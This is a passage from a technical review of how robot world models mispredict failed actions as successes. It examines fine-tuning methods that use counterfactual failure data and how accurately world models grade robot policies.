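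The evidence about extra training has a similar weakness. After training on GR1 recordings, the smaller DreamDojo model completed 92% of ordinary tasks instead of 14%, while its failure preservation dropped from 48.7% to 23.1%. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that training on successes improves ordinary performance without teaching the model about failure. The model preserved failure in nine comparisons, down from 19. That drop is suggestive (*p* ≈ 0.03), but less so because many pairs of models could be compared. In the larger model, completion rose from 18% to 92% and failure preservation did not change.

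The drop could also happen without any change in how the model handles failures. Before the extra training, most baseline videos probably failed, and two failed attempts by an unstable model can easily look different, so the first score mostly measures variation between bad videos. Afterwards, most baselines succeed, so a video that differs from its baseline is more likely to show a preserved failure. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't show how the extra training affected optimism.

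The comparison also does not isolate the effect of successful examples, because the extra training introduced a particular robot, its cameras and its joint commands. The right comparison would be a version trained on the same number of GR1 recordings, many of them failures. The "success-only" description may also be inexact, since the milk-carton recording shows that people do record GR1 failures.

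### Do text-conditioned models resist success better?

Wan2.1 has the best failure-preservation score, 87.2%, and the lowest completion rate of the text-conditioned models, 58%. If that completion rate held in the failure test, at least 29 of its 87 percentage points came from comparisons with a failed baseline. Yang and colleagues give an example in which Wan2.1's baseline fails completely, leaving no success for the model to repeat, and conclude that its low bias reflects inability. But annotators rated Wan2.1's baselines closer to the real recordings than those of the other two models in the pilot, with an average of 3.5 out of 5. Inability therefore explains some of the score, but it isn't clear how much.

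Rarely showing success doesn't explain the other leading models' scores for failure preservation. Wan2.2 and HappyHorse complete 92% and 96% of ordinary tasks, about the same as the DreamDojo-GR1 models, but score 56.4% for failure preservation, while the DreamDojo-GR1 models score 12.8% and 23.1%. Kling completes every ordinary task and still scores 35.9%.

Even so, a higher score doesn't show that these models are less affected by a success prior. Their prompts often describe the failure in words, while an action-conditioned model has to infer what will happen from joint positions. Changing a prompt can also alter a video for reasons unrelated to failure. In the apple task, the baseline prompt doesn't specify who picks up the apple, but the weak-grip and premature-release prompts add "a robot with black hands", which could be enough to change the video.

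Only one pair of results uses the same underlying model. Cosmos-GR1 14B scored 15.4% (six comparisons) when steered by commands and 30.8% (12 comparisons) when steered by text. A gap that large would be common even if the two modes were equally good (*p* ≈ 0.18). The text version was also much worse at keeping objects intact: 56% of its ordinary clips passed that check, compared with 96% for the command version. Some of its extra "different" verdicts could therefore come from distorted or missing objects.

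A control would help separate these explanations. For each text-conditioned model, a researcher could reword the successful prompt without changing its meaning, generate a second video and give both videos to the same judge. A score of 56% would be much less impressive if 40% of these pairs were also judged "different" than if only 5% were. For an action-conditioned model, the equivalent is a small change to the commands that still lets the robot succeed when it executes them.

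## Experiments that change the training data

MiraBench couldn't isolate the effect of training on successes. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues published a series of better-controlled comparisons, in which they fine-tuned copies of one released model on different mixes of recordings for the same number of steps. Their results suggest that the number of failures in the training data matters less than whether those failures show what a different action would have done in the same situation.

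### Turning successes into failures

Xu and colleagues' method, CureWM, builds training data from *counterfactual replays*, the altered demonstrations that they execute to see which ones fail. The replays keep the original commands up to a chosen moment, such as when the gripper closes, and then alter them in the same six ways as MiraBench. Xu and colleagues add both the failed and the successful replays to the original training data, then fine-tune the released model with its original training objective.

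A failed replay and its demonstration begin identically and diverge only where their commands differ, so a model that ignores the commands can't fit both. Xu and colleagues proved that a model can ignore the action without fitting its training data any worse, but training on these pairs rules that out.

The main experiment used Cosmos Policy, a model that outputs robot actions, a predicted image of the result and a value for the attempt. The training target for the value is 0 if the attempt fails. If it succeeds, the target is 1 at the final step and shrinks by 1% for each step remaining. Xu and colleagues replayed 27 demonstrations from LIBERO-Goal, one of the four task sets in the simulated benchmark LIBERO, and added 242 failed and 580 successful replays to the training data. For testing, they made another 484 failed and 1,196 successful replays from other demonstrations.

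| Result on LIBERO-Goal | Released model | Fine-tuned on the original data | Fine-tuned with CureWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing actions predicted to succeed | 79.1% | 79.5% | 30.2% |
| Succeeding actions predicted to succeed | 69.5% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| AUROC | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.743 |

The released model predicted success slightly more often for failing actions than for succeeding ones. Its optimism rate was 79%, and it was almost completely insensitive to whether an action would fail, since it gave most actions a high value. CureWM made the model distinguish the two kinds of action, but it also raised the false-alarm rate, the share of succeeding actions wrongly predicted to fail, from 31% to 38%.

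The 30.2% is also the best of four results. Three more copies trained with CureWM had optimism rates of 37.6%, 40.9% and 43.0%, for an average of 37.9% across all four.

Three of the six alterations account for most of the gain. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips, from 0.41 to 0.72 for wrist tilts and from 0.57 to 0.78 for premature releases. It hardly changed for the other three. The improvement on wrist tilts came with more false alarms on harmless tilts, which rose from 35% to 68%.

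To test whether the model had only learned which alterations usually cause failure, Xu and colleagues compared replays with the same alteration at the same severity. The average AUROC still rose from 0.537 to 0.714, so the model was also using information specific to each attempt.

What the model learned carried over to some new kinds of failure. When all premature releases were removed from the added data, optimism about premature releases still fell from 52% to 23% in one group of 31 failures. The model may have learned much the same thing from examples of weak grips, that a loose hand drops things. When wrist tilts were removed, however, optimism rose from 58% to 70% in one group of 33 tilts that caused failures. The model seems to have learned more about grip than about failure in general.

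Most of the demonstrations behind the "held-out" test scenes were already in the original training data, in their successful form. Of the 484 failures, 431 came from these demonstrations, and the released model's optimism rate was 86% on those and 26% on the other 53. The model would show this gap if it had memorized how each familiar scene ended, but the 53 failures come from only three demonstrations, so the difference could also reflect the tasks or the types of failure. CureWM reduced optimism on these 53 failures too, to 11%.

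### A low optimism rate that means nothing

CureWM used no replays from the other three LIBERO task sets, so results on those sets show whether its benefits transfer. On LIBERO-Spatial, optimism fell from 64% to 48% and AUROC rose by about 0.11. On LIBERO-Object, optimism fell from 54% to 37% and AUROC rose by about 0.12.

LIBERO-10 was the exception. The released model already predicted failure for nearly everything there, and CureWM didn't change that. The optimism rate was still 2.51%, the false-alarm rate was 99.4% and the AUROC was 0.493.

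The reason may be that the value shrinks with distance from the goal. At 1% per step, the target for a successful attempt drops below 0.5 when more than 69 steps remain, and LIBERO-10 consists of long tasks. Even a perfect model would then score many good actions below the fixed threshold of 0.5, so they would count as failures. The threshold can't explain the AUROC, though, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the actions.

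### More failures, or better comparisons?

According to the frequency claim, models are optimistic because successes outnumber failures in training. The original LIBERO data already included 300 failed attempts among 2,000 records, or 15%. Xu and colleagues then tried several ways of adding more failures. The failure shares in the table are calculated from their record counts.

| Records added to the original 2,000 | Records labeled as failures | Optimism rate | Success–failure gap |
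|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 79.5% | 0.003 |
| 822 repeats of the existing failures | 40% | 78.3% | 0.004 |
| CureWM: 242 failed and 580 successful replays | 19% | 30.2% | 0.282 |
| Only the 242 failed replays | 24% | 49.0% | 0.152 |
| The 242 failed replays, with 580 successful ones from other demonstrations | 19% | 60.1% | 0.107 |
| All 822 replays, labeled as failures whatever happened | 40% | 57.9% | 0.103 |

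Repeating the existing failures until they made up 40% of the records lowered optimism by about one percentage point. CureWM lowered it by 49 points while raising the share of failures only from 15% to 19%.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because record counts don't determine how often the model trains on each record. The training program has two sampling settings, both at 0.5. Their names suggest that it takes half of its examples from demonstrations and splits the other half evenly between successful and failed attempts. If so, failures were always a quarter of the examples and repeating them changed almost nothing, so the repeats would be little evidence about the effect of frequency. But the original model would have stayed optimistic even though a quarter of its training examples were failures, so a shortage of failures would still not easily explain its optimism.

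A second experiment compared two sources of new failures. Xu and colleagues ran the released policy 8,000 times on LIBERO-Goal and collected 238 failures, most of them on two of the ten tasks. They chose 140 of these and 140 counterfactual failures, with the same number from each task. They then trained on each set separately, using the same successful replays and 7,500 steps each time.

| Source of new failures | Optimism rate | Average value, failing actions | Average value, succeeding actions | Gap |
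|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| Policy failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Counterfactual failures | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The policy failures lowered the model's values for failing and succeeding actions by similar amounts. The counterfactual failures lowered the values of failing actions by 0.131 and barely changed those of succeeding actions. Since the number of failures was the same, frequency can't explain the difference.

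A likely explanation is that the counterfactual failures isolate the effect of the action. Suppose a robot policy drops a cup after approaching it from an unusual angle. The recording differs from a successful demonstration in the arm's path, the timing and the views of the cup, and the model could associate any of these with failure. In a counterfactual replay, everything matches the successful demonstration until the hand opens too soon. Of the 140 policy failures, 69 had a recorded success from the same initial state, but all 69 pairs diverged at the first action.

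But the test set favored the counterfactual failures because it used the same six alterations at the same severity levels. A test on new policy failures might have narrowed or reversed the gap. Xu and colleagues note that the two sources also differ in the type and timing of failures and the situations covered, so shared beginnings may not be the only reason for the result. They do not conclude that policy failures are useless, and they did not test FACT, a concurrent method that trains on failed policy attempts but also changes how the model learns from them.

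The successful replays may help by showing which alterations are harmless. Without them, optimism was 49.0% in one trained copy and 43.4% in another. With successful replays from other demonstrations, it was 60.1% and 44.8%. All four figures are above the CureWM range of 30.2% to 43.0%, but the lowest is only 0.4 points above it.

Correct labels matter too. When Xu and colleagues labeled every replay as a failure, the model looked better than CureWM on the training failures, with an optimism rate of 10.3% against 16.9%. But it also gave the matching successes an average value of only 0.147, so it had mostly learned to predict failure.

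Other results fit the idea that models need varied actions more than they need failures. Gaggar and colleagues improved predictions of changed actions by adding random noise to an expert's commands, without selecting for failure. But how often an outcome appears in training also matters. In the falling-pencil experiment by Pu and colleagues, the model could predict that a new pencil would fall in the direction most common in training, even when it leaned a different way.

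These findings are compatible, because frequency may set a model's default prediction while comparisons between actions teach it when to predict something else. To test this, a researcher could keep CureWM's failed replays, add ten times as many ordinary successes, and check that the training program samples both in proportion to their numbers. If optimism returned, frequency would matter even when the data contain good comparisons. Xu and colleagues did not vary the share of matched pairs in this way.

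### From better scores to better videos

An override appears in the images a model predicts, and more accurate values don't guarantee more accurate images. On 231 of the test failures, Xu and colleagues compared Cosmos Policy's values with its predicted images. CureWM reduced optimism from 73% to 28% in the values but only from 56% to 45% in the images. For wrist tilts, optimism in the values fell from 94% to 24%, but 82% of the images still looked more like the successful recording than the failed one. The model could therefore give an attempt a low value and still depict it as a success.

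Ctrl-World, a robot model that generates only video, improved slightly in simulation. On ten held-out pairs of actions, the number of failures that looked like successes fell from eight to six, which could easily be chance.

The results were much clearer on a physical robot arm that picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere. Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned Ctrl-World on successful recordings of the scene. The model's predictions for 65 of 71 real failures then looked like successes by their measure of image distance. They continued training one copy on successes only and another, the CureWM copy, on a mixture that included 90 failed replays. On 30 new failures, the success-only copy produced 27 success-like predictions, compared with 10 from the CureWM copy and 12 from a second CureWM copy.

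The improvement came mainly from the failing actions. In the first half of the test, their average score fell from 0.184 to −0.027 (a positive score means the image is closer to the success), while the score for succeeding actions fell only from 0.249 to 0.224. Human raters judged fewer of the videos to be successes than the distance measure indicated, but they also saw an improvement over the model before this last stage of training.

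This experiment doesn't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of comparison, because it changed both. The success-only copy trained on 31 recordings with no failures, while the CureWM copy trained on 145, of which 62% were failures. With just the 24 successful replays added to its data, the success-only copy still got all 15 failures in the first half of the test wrong, so extra recordings of successes weren't enough.

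The repair also didn't transfer to a new task. Training on cube-picking failures improved predictions for picking up cubes, but training on cup failures first did not.

### Objects that barely respond

A model can mispredict failures without being biased toward success. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this in November 2026, when they tested five pretrained world models on 1,200 short simulated clips of a gripper touching or holding objects. About half of the clips involved failures. They compared the models with a baseline that repeats the first frame.

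A tracking program followed points on the gripper and the object for 16 frames, or about one second. The table gives the average distance in pixels between the predicted and correct positions, before and after further training on the researchers' own data.

| Prediction | Gripper error before | Gripper error after | Object error before | Object error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frame repeated | 9.47 | – | 9.38 | – |
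| DreamDojo | 9.54 | 7.61 | 9.57 | 11.62 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.63 | 2.25 | 9.60 | 7.12 |
| Cosmos3 Edge | 7.42 | 3.05 | 8.40 | 7.52 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 5.87 | 2.12 | 9.07 | 6.51 |
| Cosmos3 Super | 6.32 | 2.59 | 8.63 | 7.06 |

Before the extra training, the best model's object error was only 10.4% below that of the frozen frame, and two models did worse than the frozen frame.

DreamDojo and LingBot-VA also did worse on the gripper, which suggests that they weren't using the robot's commands at all. One possible reason is that Zhao and colleagues gave DreamDojo new inputs for this robot's commands, with weights that started at zero, so the commands could have had no effect until training changed the weights. LingBot-VA also has a trainable component for reading the commands. The two models' early results may therefore be weak evidence of what either had learned from its original data.

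The Cosmos3 models are more informative. Nano's gripper error was 38% lower than the frozen frame's, but its object error was only 3% lower. It moved the arm roughly as commanded but failed to predict the arm's effect on the object. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, objects stay near their starting positions when they should turn, tilt or move. Li, Zhang and colleagues likewise found in *PhysResponse* that objects hardly moved in many generated videos.

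Nano's default looks more like stillness than success. If it simply favored success, it should have done well on clips where the gripper holds an object securely, but its object error there was 11.8 pixels. That is almost as high as the 12.1 pixels for failed grasps with a closed hand, while the error for failed contact with an open hand was only 8.0 pixels.

These numbers don't measure stillness directly, because an object that moves in the wrong direction can produce the same error as one that stays still. The clips are also too short to show how most attempts end, and the simulated scenes may have been unlike the models' training data.

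Nano also did badly when Zhao and colleagues compared its predictions for two different actions from the same starting frame. Across 100 pairs, they subtracted one predicted video from the other and compared the result with the true difference. Nano's predictions did change with the action, but the error in the predicted difference was 7.35, higher than the 6.06 that comes from predicting no difference.

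### Training on 62,000 simulated attempts

Zhao and colleagues took the extra training data from the 62,000 simulated attempts they had made by shifting, turning or mistiming successful grasps. Failures appear in 22% of those attempts, but in 45% of the 25,600 short segments the researchers selected. Their method, WorldReforge, also adds one training signal that gives more weight to the part of the image around the object and another that teaches the network to follow points on the object's surface.

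For Cosmos3 Nano, the new data alone reduced object error by 25%, and the added signals brought the reduction to 28%. The improvement was 35% on objects that weren't in the new data. The error for pairs of actions fell from 7.35 to 4.17, which was low enough to do better than predicting no difference. The model's videos also matched real recordings more closely, including recordings of failures, although the extra training used only simulated data.

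DreamDojo's object error rose by 21%, even though its gripper error fell. Failure data evidently doesn't help every model predict what happens to the object.

To test how much of the benefit came from failures, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Nano on four small datasets of 1,536 segments each and measured the object error in three situations.

| Training segments | Failed grasp, hand closed | Failed contact, hand open | Successful hold |
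|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.05 | 7.98 | 11.79 |
| All successful holds | 12.78 | 7.21 | 7.09 |
| Half holds, half closed-hand failures | 10.48 | 6.27 | 7.33 |
| Half holds, half open-hand failures | 11.82 | 6.71 | 7.16 |
| Half holds, a quarter of each failure | 11.22 | 6.49 | 7.59 |

Training only on successes made predictions of closed-hand failures 6% worse, as expected under the success-prior hypothesis, but improved predictions of open-hand failures by 10%. Across the whole test set, it reduced the error from 9.07 to 7.70, while the best mixture reduced it to 7.06. Training without any failures therefore achieved about two thirds of the best mixture's improvement, probably because the model was getting used to the robot and the simulator.

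The type of failure mattered as well as the number. Three of the datasets were half failures, but the models trained on them had errors on closed-hand tests ranging from 10.48, when all the failures were closed-hand, to 11.82, when all were open-hand. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that equal numbers of failures can have very different effects. Only one model seems to have been trained on each dataset, so the smaller differences in the table could be noise.

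### Failures from a model fine-tuned on successes

Prophet, the world model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, still generated failures after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone, so a model doesn't always need recent examples of failure to generate one. But the kind of failure matters. In the examples, the arm stops short of its target or drifts away after contact. A model can get much of this right by moving the arm as commanded, because a hand that never reaches a cup can't lift it. A weak grip is harder to generate, since the arm follows the same path as in a successful lift and only the fingers differ. Many failures in Xu and colleagues' robot test were of that kind, which may be why success-only training gave such a different result there.

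Prophet had also trained on far more varied data before the fine-tuning, from a mixture of robot datasets that included DROID. DROID's public release contains thousands of failed attempts. Prophet could have learned how objects respond when a robot misses them from these failures or from the many different movements in the successful recordings.

Prophet's developers give no failure rate, but their training results are indirect evidence that it showed failures fairly regularly. They used Prophet to train robot policies by trial and error. A policy made a group of attempts inside the world model, an AI judge scored each as a success or a failure, and the policy learned from how each score differed from the group's average. If every attempt had looked like a success, the scores would all have been equal and the policy would have learned nothing. Instead, three policies trained this way succeeded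 25 to 30 percentage points more often on a real robot. A noisy judge could also have produced varied scores, but random scores would be unlikely to improve all three policies.

While collecting Prophet's successful recordings on the real robot, operators sometimes adjusted an object's position partway through an attempt. Prophet also learned from these adjustments, which nobody intended, and occasionally generated similar ones, so objects in its videos could move without the robot touching them. In some cases, a world model might turn a failure into a success because people did the same in its training data.

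### Near misses and matched pairs

Failures that almost succeed should be especially useful for teaching a model what separates success from failure. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a world model on about 50 successes and 50 near misses per task, such as slightly off-center grasps. The outcome in the generated video matched the actual outcome in 92% and 90% of test attempts on two simulated tasks, and in 90% on a real robot. Without the near misses, the figures fell to 60%, 66% and 54%.

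If half of the test attempts were successes, a model that always showed success would score 50%, so the lower figures could reflect a strong success bias. They could also reflect a mix of failures shown as successes and successes shown as failures, because the published percentages combine both kinds of error. Leaving out the near misses removed about half of the training recordings, so some of the decline may come from less data.

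The near misses needed to train a world model can change as the robot improves. In one of the real-robot tasks, a policy trained inside the world model learned to move in front of a cube instead of pushing it properly, because the world model mispredicted the result of that movement. Adding recordings of the new policy's attempts to the world model's training data corrected the problem.

*WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of adding failures separately from the effect of matching them with successes. Its world model predicts a compressed description of the future, not video, and this prediction helps to train a policy. Adding failed attempts to the world model's training data raised the policy's success rate by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points across five test settings. A further stage paired each successful segment with a similar-looking failure from the same task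 and trained the model to tell them apart. This added another 0.6 to 2.7 points, more than the unmatched failures had added in each of the five settings. The matching stage also involved more training and a new objective, so the pairing may not account for the whole additional gain.

### What the repairs cost

Training a model on failed replays can make it worse at controlling a robot. Cosmos Policy both chooses actions and predicts their results, so the failed replays also train it to produce failing actions. Xu and colleagues saw this effect on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks.

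| Extra training on RoboCasa | AUROC for detecting failures | Drawers opened, of 30 | Double doors closed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.634 | 28 | 30 |
| Grasping replays, 5,000 steps | 0.674 | 17 | 23 |
| Grasping replays, 20,000 steps | 0.677 | 26 | 29 |
| Grasping, drawer and door replays, 5,000 steps | 0.839 | 25 | 26 |
| Grasping, drawer and door replays, 20,000 steps | 0.780 | 25 | 28 |

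After 5,000 steps on grasping replays, the robot opened the drawer in 17 of 30 attempts instead of 28. Longer training reversed most of this drop. Adding replays of the drawer and door tasks also reduced it and greatly improved failure detection. With only 30 attempts per task, the difference between 28 and 25 could be chance, but the drop to 17 is too large to dismiss.

To test whether the model was learning bad actions, Xu and colleagues stopped training it to reproduce the actions in failed replays, while still training it to predict their results. After 5,000 steps, it closed the double doors in all 30 attempts, up from 23, but opened the drawer in only 20. Imitating failures seems to explain part of the damage. The loss was smaller on LIBERO, where average task success fell from 98.7% to 96.8% after fine-tuning on the original data and to 96.6% with CureWM, so nearly all of the loss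 came from fine-tuning itself.

WorldReforge training can also lower video quality. An automatic judge rated 83% of LingBot-VA's predictions of real failures free of obvious visual defects before the training and 58% after it. The share rose from 90% to 100% for DreamDojo and from 99% to 100% for Cosmos3 Nano.

Failure data take a lot of work to collect outside simulation. For the cup task, Xu and colleagues had to execute 140 altered sequences on the robot to obtain 107 failures. Researchers can't skip this step by assuming that every altered action fails, because some attempts with a tilted wrist still succeeded.

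Better predictions have not yet made the robots more successful in these tests. Xu and colleagues had Cosmos Policy choose the highest-valued of several candidate actions and found no clear improvement in task success.

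## World models used to grade robot policies

A world model that turns failures into successes should give robot policies higher scores than they deserve. Several research teams have compared world-model scores with results from real robots or conventional simulators. The scores were too high in some of these tests and too low in others, so a bias toward success is only one source of error.

### From generated video to a success rate

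The usual procedure is *closed-loop* evaluation. The policy reacts to the frames the world model generates, and a person or a vision-language model judges each finished attempt. The share of successes over many attempts is the policy's predicted success rate. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) runs a version called WorldGym, with three policies and 17 tasks. Each task has ten starting images, and each policy makes three attempts from each image, acting for 40 frames per attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 judges each attempt from only three frames, at the start, middle and end.

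Researchers usually report two measures of how well a world model's predicted success rates agree with the real ones. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the predicted and real rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures errors in ranking. For each policy, researchers find the other policies that the world model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest difference in real success rate. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies. If three policies really succeed 70%, 60% and 30% of the time, and the world model swaps the first two, the largest differences are 10, 10 and 0 points, so the MMRV is about 6.7 points, or 0.067.

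Neither measure detects inflated scores. A world model that added 20 points to every policy's success rate would have a perfect correlation and an MMRV of zero.

### How constant optimism narrows the gap

Suppose a world model shows every real success correctly but shows 40% of real failures as successes. If a policy succeeds in 20 of 100 real trials, the model would show 32 of its 80 failures as successes.

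| Real success rate | Failures shown as successes | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 points | 52% |
| 50% | 20 points | 70% |
| 80% | 8 points | 88% |

The weakest policy gains 32 points and the strongest only 8, because the weakest has more failures that the model can turn into successes. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between the two shrinks from 60 points to 36. Similar policies also become harder to tell apart. Distinguishing a policy with a 50% success rate from one with a 60% rate would take more than twice as many trials as it would with a perfect model.

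World models can also turn successes into failures. If *s* is the real success rate, *o* the optimism rate and *f* the share of successes shown as failures, then

predicted rate = *o* + (1 − *o* − *f*) × *s*.

If *o* is 40% and *f* is 20%, the model overrates policies whose true success rate is below 67% and underrates those above it. A model that underrates a strong policy may therefore still overrate a weak one.

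A world model that turns the same share of every policy's failures into successes still ranks the policies correctly, but that share may depend on how a policy fails. Suppose policy A succeeds 60% of the time and usually fails by missing the object, which the model turns into a success 10% of the time. Policy B succeeds 50% of the time and usually fails through a weak grip, which the model turns into a success 80% of the time. The predicted success rates are about 64% for A and 90% for B, so the model ranks the worse policy higher. Xu and colleagues showed that the share can vary this much between types of failure, but they did not test how their repaired models rank policies.

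### Predicted and real success rates

In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found errors in both directions. They compared their world model with the LIBERO simulator, not a real robot, and used GPT-4o to judge the videos. They tested OpenVLA and versions of it with random noise added to the actions. OpenVLA's own attempts in LIBERO were part of the world model's training data.

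| Policy and tasks | Success rate in LIBERO | Success rate in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 47% | 16% |
| Noise level 0.1, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| Noise level 0.2, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| Noise level 0.5, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The world model underrated the familiar, unmodified policy on every set of tasks and overrated every noisy version. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that it preserves rankings, which is true within each half of the table. But the first half ranks tasks for a single policy, and the second half compares noisy policies that all did badly in LIBERO. The ranking doesn't hold across the two halves. The unmodified policy averages 67% in LIBERO, 58 points above the version with the least noise, but in the world model it averages 42%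 and the least noisy version scores 50%. The margins of error are wide enough for chance to explain the reversal, but not the loss of the 58-point lead.

No single pair of values for *o* and *f* fits both halves. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the model is more likely to invent successes when actions are unfamiliar. Insensitivity to the actions could also explain the result. A model that smoothed out a little noise would show roughly what the unmodified policy would have done, which would fit the similar scores of 42% and 50%. More noise did lower the score, so the model was not ignoring the actions entirely.

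Two tests on real robots found that world models underrated policies, and neither found overrating. *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies on a robot arm and had people judge the videos. The world model closely reproduced how often each policy followed its instructions, such as reaching for the right object, but underestimated how often the policies completed their tasks. Guo and colleagues note that it simulated collisions, sliding and rotation poorly. It also sometimes failed to reproduce how policies on the real robot kept retrying after a failed attempt.

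Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a larger test of eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, with more than 1,600 real trials. Its world model is the video generator Veo 2, trained further on robot data. People scored eight-second videos of 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, but the model ranked the policies accurately.

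The ranking also held up when the researchers changed the scenes. They tested the best policy with a new background, small distracting objects, large distracting objects, and an unfamiliar object to handle. Across these four conditions, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. With only four conditions, unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. All the policies did badly with an unfamiliar object, which made them hard to rank on that task.

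These results don't contradict the optimism that Xu and colleagues found in Ctrl-World, because their tests used fixed robot commands. In closed-loop evaluation, a distorted frame can lead the policy to choose a bad action that it would not have chosen on a real robot. The world model can then underrate the policy even if it shows the result of that action correctly. Ctrl-World's training data may also have helped, since about 19,000 of its 95,599 recordings were failures.

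Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *GroundedDream* that Ctrl-World overrated policies, especially weaker versions of a policy, which narrowed the gaps between scores as in the worked example. Guo and colleagues relied on people to judge success, whereas Liu and colleagues used a trained scoring model. That model averages the highest-scoring parts of a video and counts the video as a success if the average is above a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold would raise every policy's score even if the videos stayed the same. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which compares seven world models, also finds that existing models often overestimate how well policies do on real robots.

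*1X World Model* (2025), a technical report from the robot company 1X, describes how a world model can overrate robot policies. When its training data contained no failures, the model generated videos in which objects moved into easier positions, grasps worked from too far away and obstacles had too little effect. Adding failures from robots running on their own helped most. Failures that operators staged by remote control had obvious patterns and did not help the model recognize the harder failures of real policies.

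1X's published charts can't show whether the finished model overrates policies, because the simulated score is a success rate, while the real one also rewards frequent attempts and subtracts points when a person has to reset the scene. The model's ranking of policies is easier to check. Versions of a policy that scored much higher in simulation usually did better on the robot too, though the margins differed.

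1X also states that a world model with 70% accuracy in predicting success or failure can pick the better of two policies 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 points. It doesn't say how many simulated attempts this takes. If the model is wrong equally often about successes and failures, the 15-point gap shrinks to 6 points in its predictions, and reaching 90% would take about 230 attempts per policy, compared with fewer than 40 for a perfect model. Simulated attempts are easy enough to run that this is practical, but more attempts can't correct a bias that favors one policy's type of failure.

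| Study | Judge | Error in success rates | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues | GPT-4o | Too low for the familiar policy, too high for noisy versions | Correct within each group, not between them |
| Guo and colleagues | People | Too low | Correct for three policies |
| Google DeepMind | People | Too low | Accurate for eight policies |
| 1X | The world model's own prediction | Scales not comparable | Usually correct when the predicted gap was large |

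Tu and colleagues report the closest agreement, with a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies tested in 90 sessions each. But their world model received the actions each policy had taken in the matching session, so the policy did not react to the generated frames. Those actions can reveal the outcome, because a robot that has picked up a cup carries it to the shelf, while one that has missed often reaches again. The result is good evidence that the model can reconstruct what happened, but weaker evidence that it can test a policy that has never run on the robot.

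Agreement also depends on which policies researchers choose. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new policy that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits an error in the simulation.

### Separating the video from the judge

A policy's score can be too high because the video shows a false success or because the judge mistakes a failure for a success. In the worked example, the world model raised the weak policy's score from 20% to 52% and the strong one's from 80% to 88%. If the judge also counts a quarter of the remaining failures as successes, the scores rise to 64% and 91%, and the gap between the policies shrinks from the original 60 points to 27.

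To separate the errors, people can label a sample of the generated videos. The success rate from their labels differs from the real robot's because of errors in the simulation, and from the automatic judge's because of errors in judging. People scored the videos for both Ctrl-World and Veo, so errors by an automatic judge can't explain why those scores were too low.

The cause of the inflation is less certain for the noisy policies that Quevedo and colleagues tested. They report that GPT-4o rarely mistook a failure for a success, which suggests that the generated videos caused it. But they checked GPT-4o on recordings from a simulator and a real robot, not on generated videos, where objects can blur, vanish or change shape.

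Vision-language models that judge whether a robot succeeded err in different directions. Khose and colleagues compared the models' judgments with human labels for 468 videos of robot tasks. The best judge, Kimi-K2.5, agreed with people on 74.4% of the videos. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5-14B labeled too many attempts successful, while Qwen2.5-VL labeled too many failed. Switching judges could therefore make the same world model look optimistic or pessimistic. MiraBench's judge, from the InternVL family, has a separate problem because it checks for differences between two videos, not for success.

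Newer judges may be more accurate, but even a perfect judge of task completion can grade a policy wrongly if the world model makes an error. If a cup jumps into the gripper without contact and ends up on the shelf, the final frame shows a completed task, so the judge would also have to check how the cup got there. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) trained a vision-language model to detect such defects, including objects that rise after a missed grasp, and used its scores to train the world model further. In tests with 160 altered action sequences, the share of videos in which people found an implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6%.

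### Whether policies fail in the right way

A world model could predict the right success rate but show the wrong failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models for this. It compared generated attempts with reference attempts in LIBERO, in RoboTwin (a simulator for two-armed robots) and on a real G1 humanoid robot. The reference data contain 50 attempts by each policy at each task, 6,900 in total.

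Two vision-language models judged success in the generated videos and agreed on 90.1% of all the videos they labeled. An expert settled the disagreements, and two other experts labeled the cause and stage of each failure. A *planning failure* means the robot chose the wrong object or step, and an *execution failure* means it chose correctly but, for example, dropped the object.

The table shows RoboTwin results for 20 tasks and five policies. The correlations measure whether the world model reproduces the differences between policies, first in overall success and then in how often they fail at each stage. The type error is the average error in the frequencies of planning and execution failures. The stage error adds up the errors across all stages of a task, so it can reach 200 points. The last row compares the simulator with a second run of itself.

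| World model | Success correlation | Stage correlation | Type error | Stage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DW05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 15.9 points | 65.5 points |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 18.4 | 72.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 0.10 | 17.1 | 63.3 |
| A2World | 0.04 | −0.06 | 21.1 | 78.3 |
| BWM | 0.04 | 0.05 | 23.6 | 75.1 |
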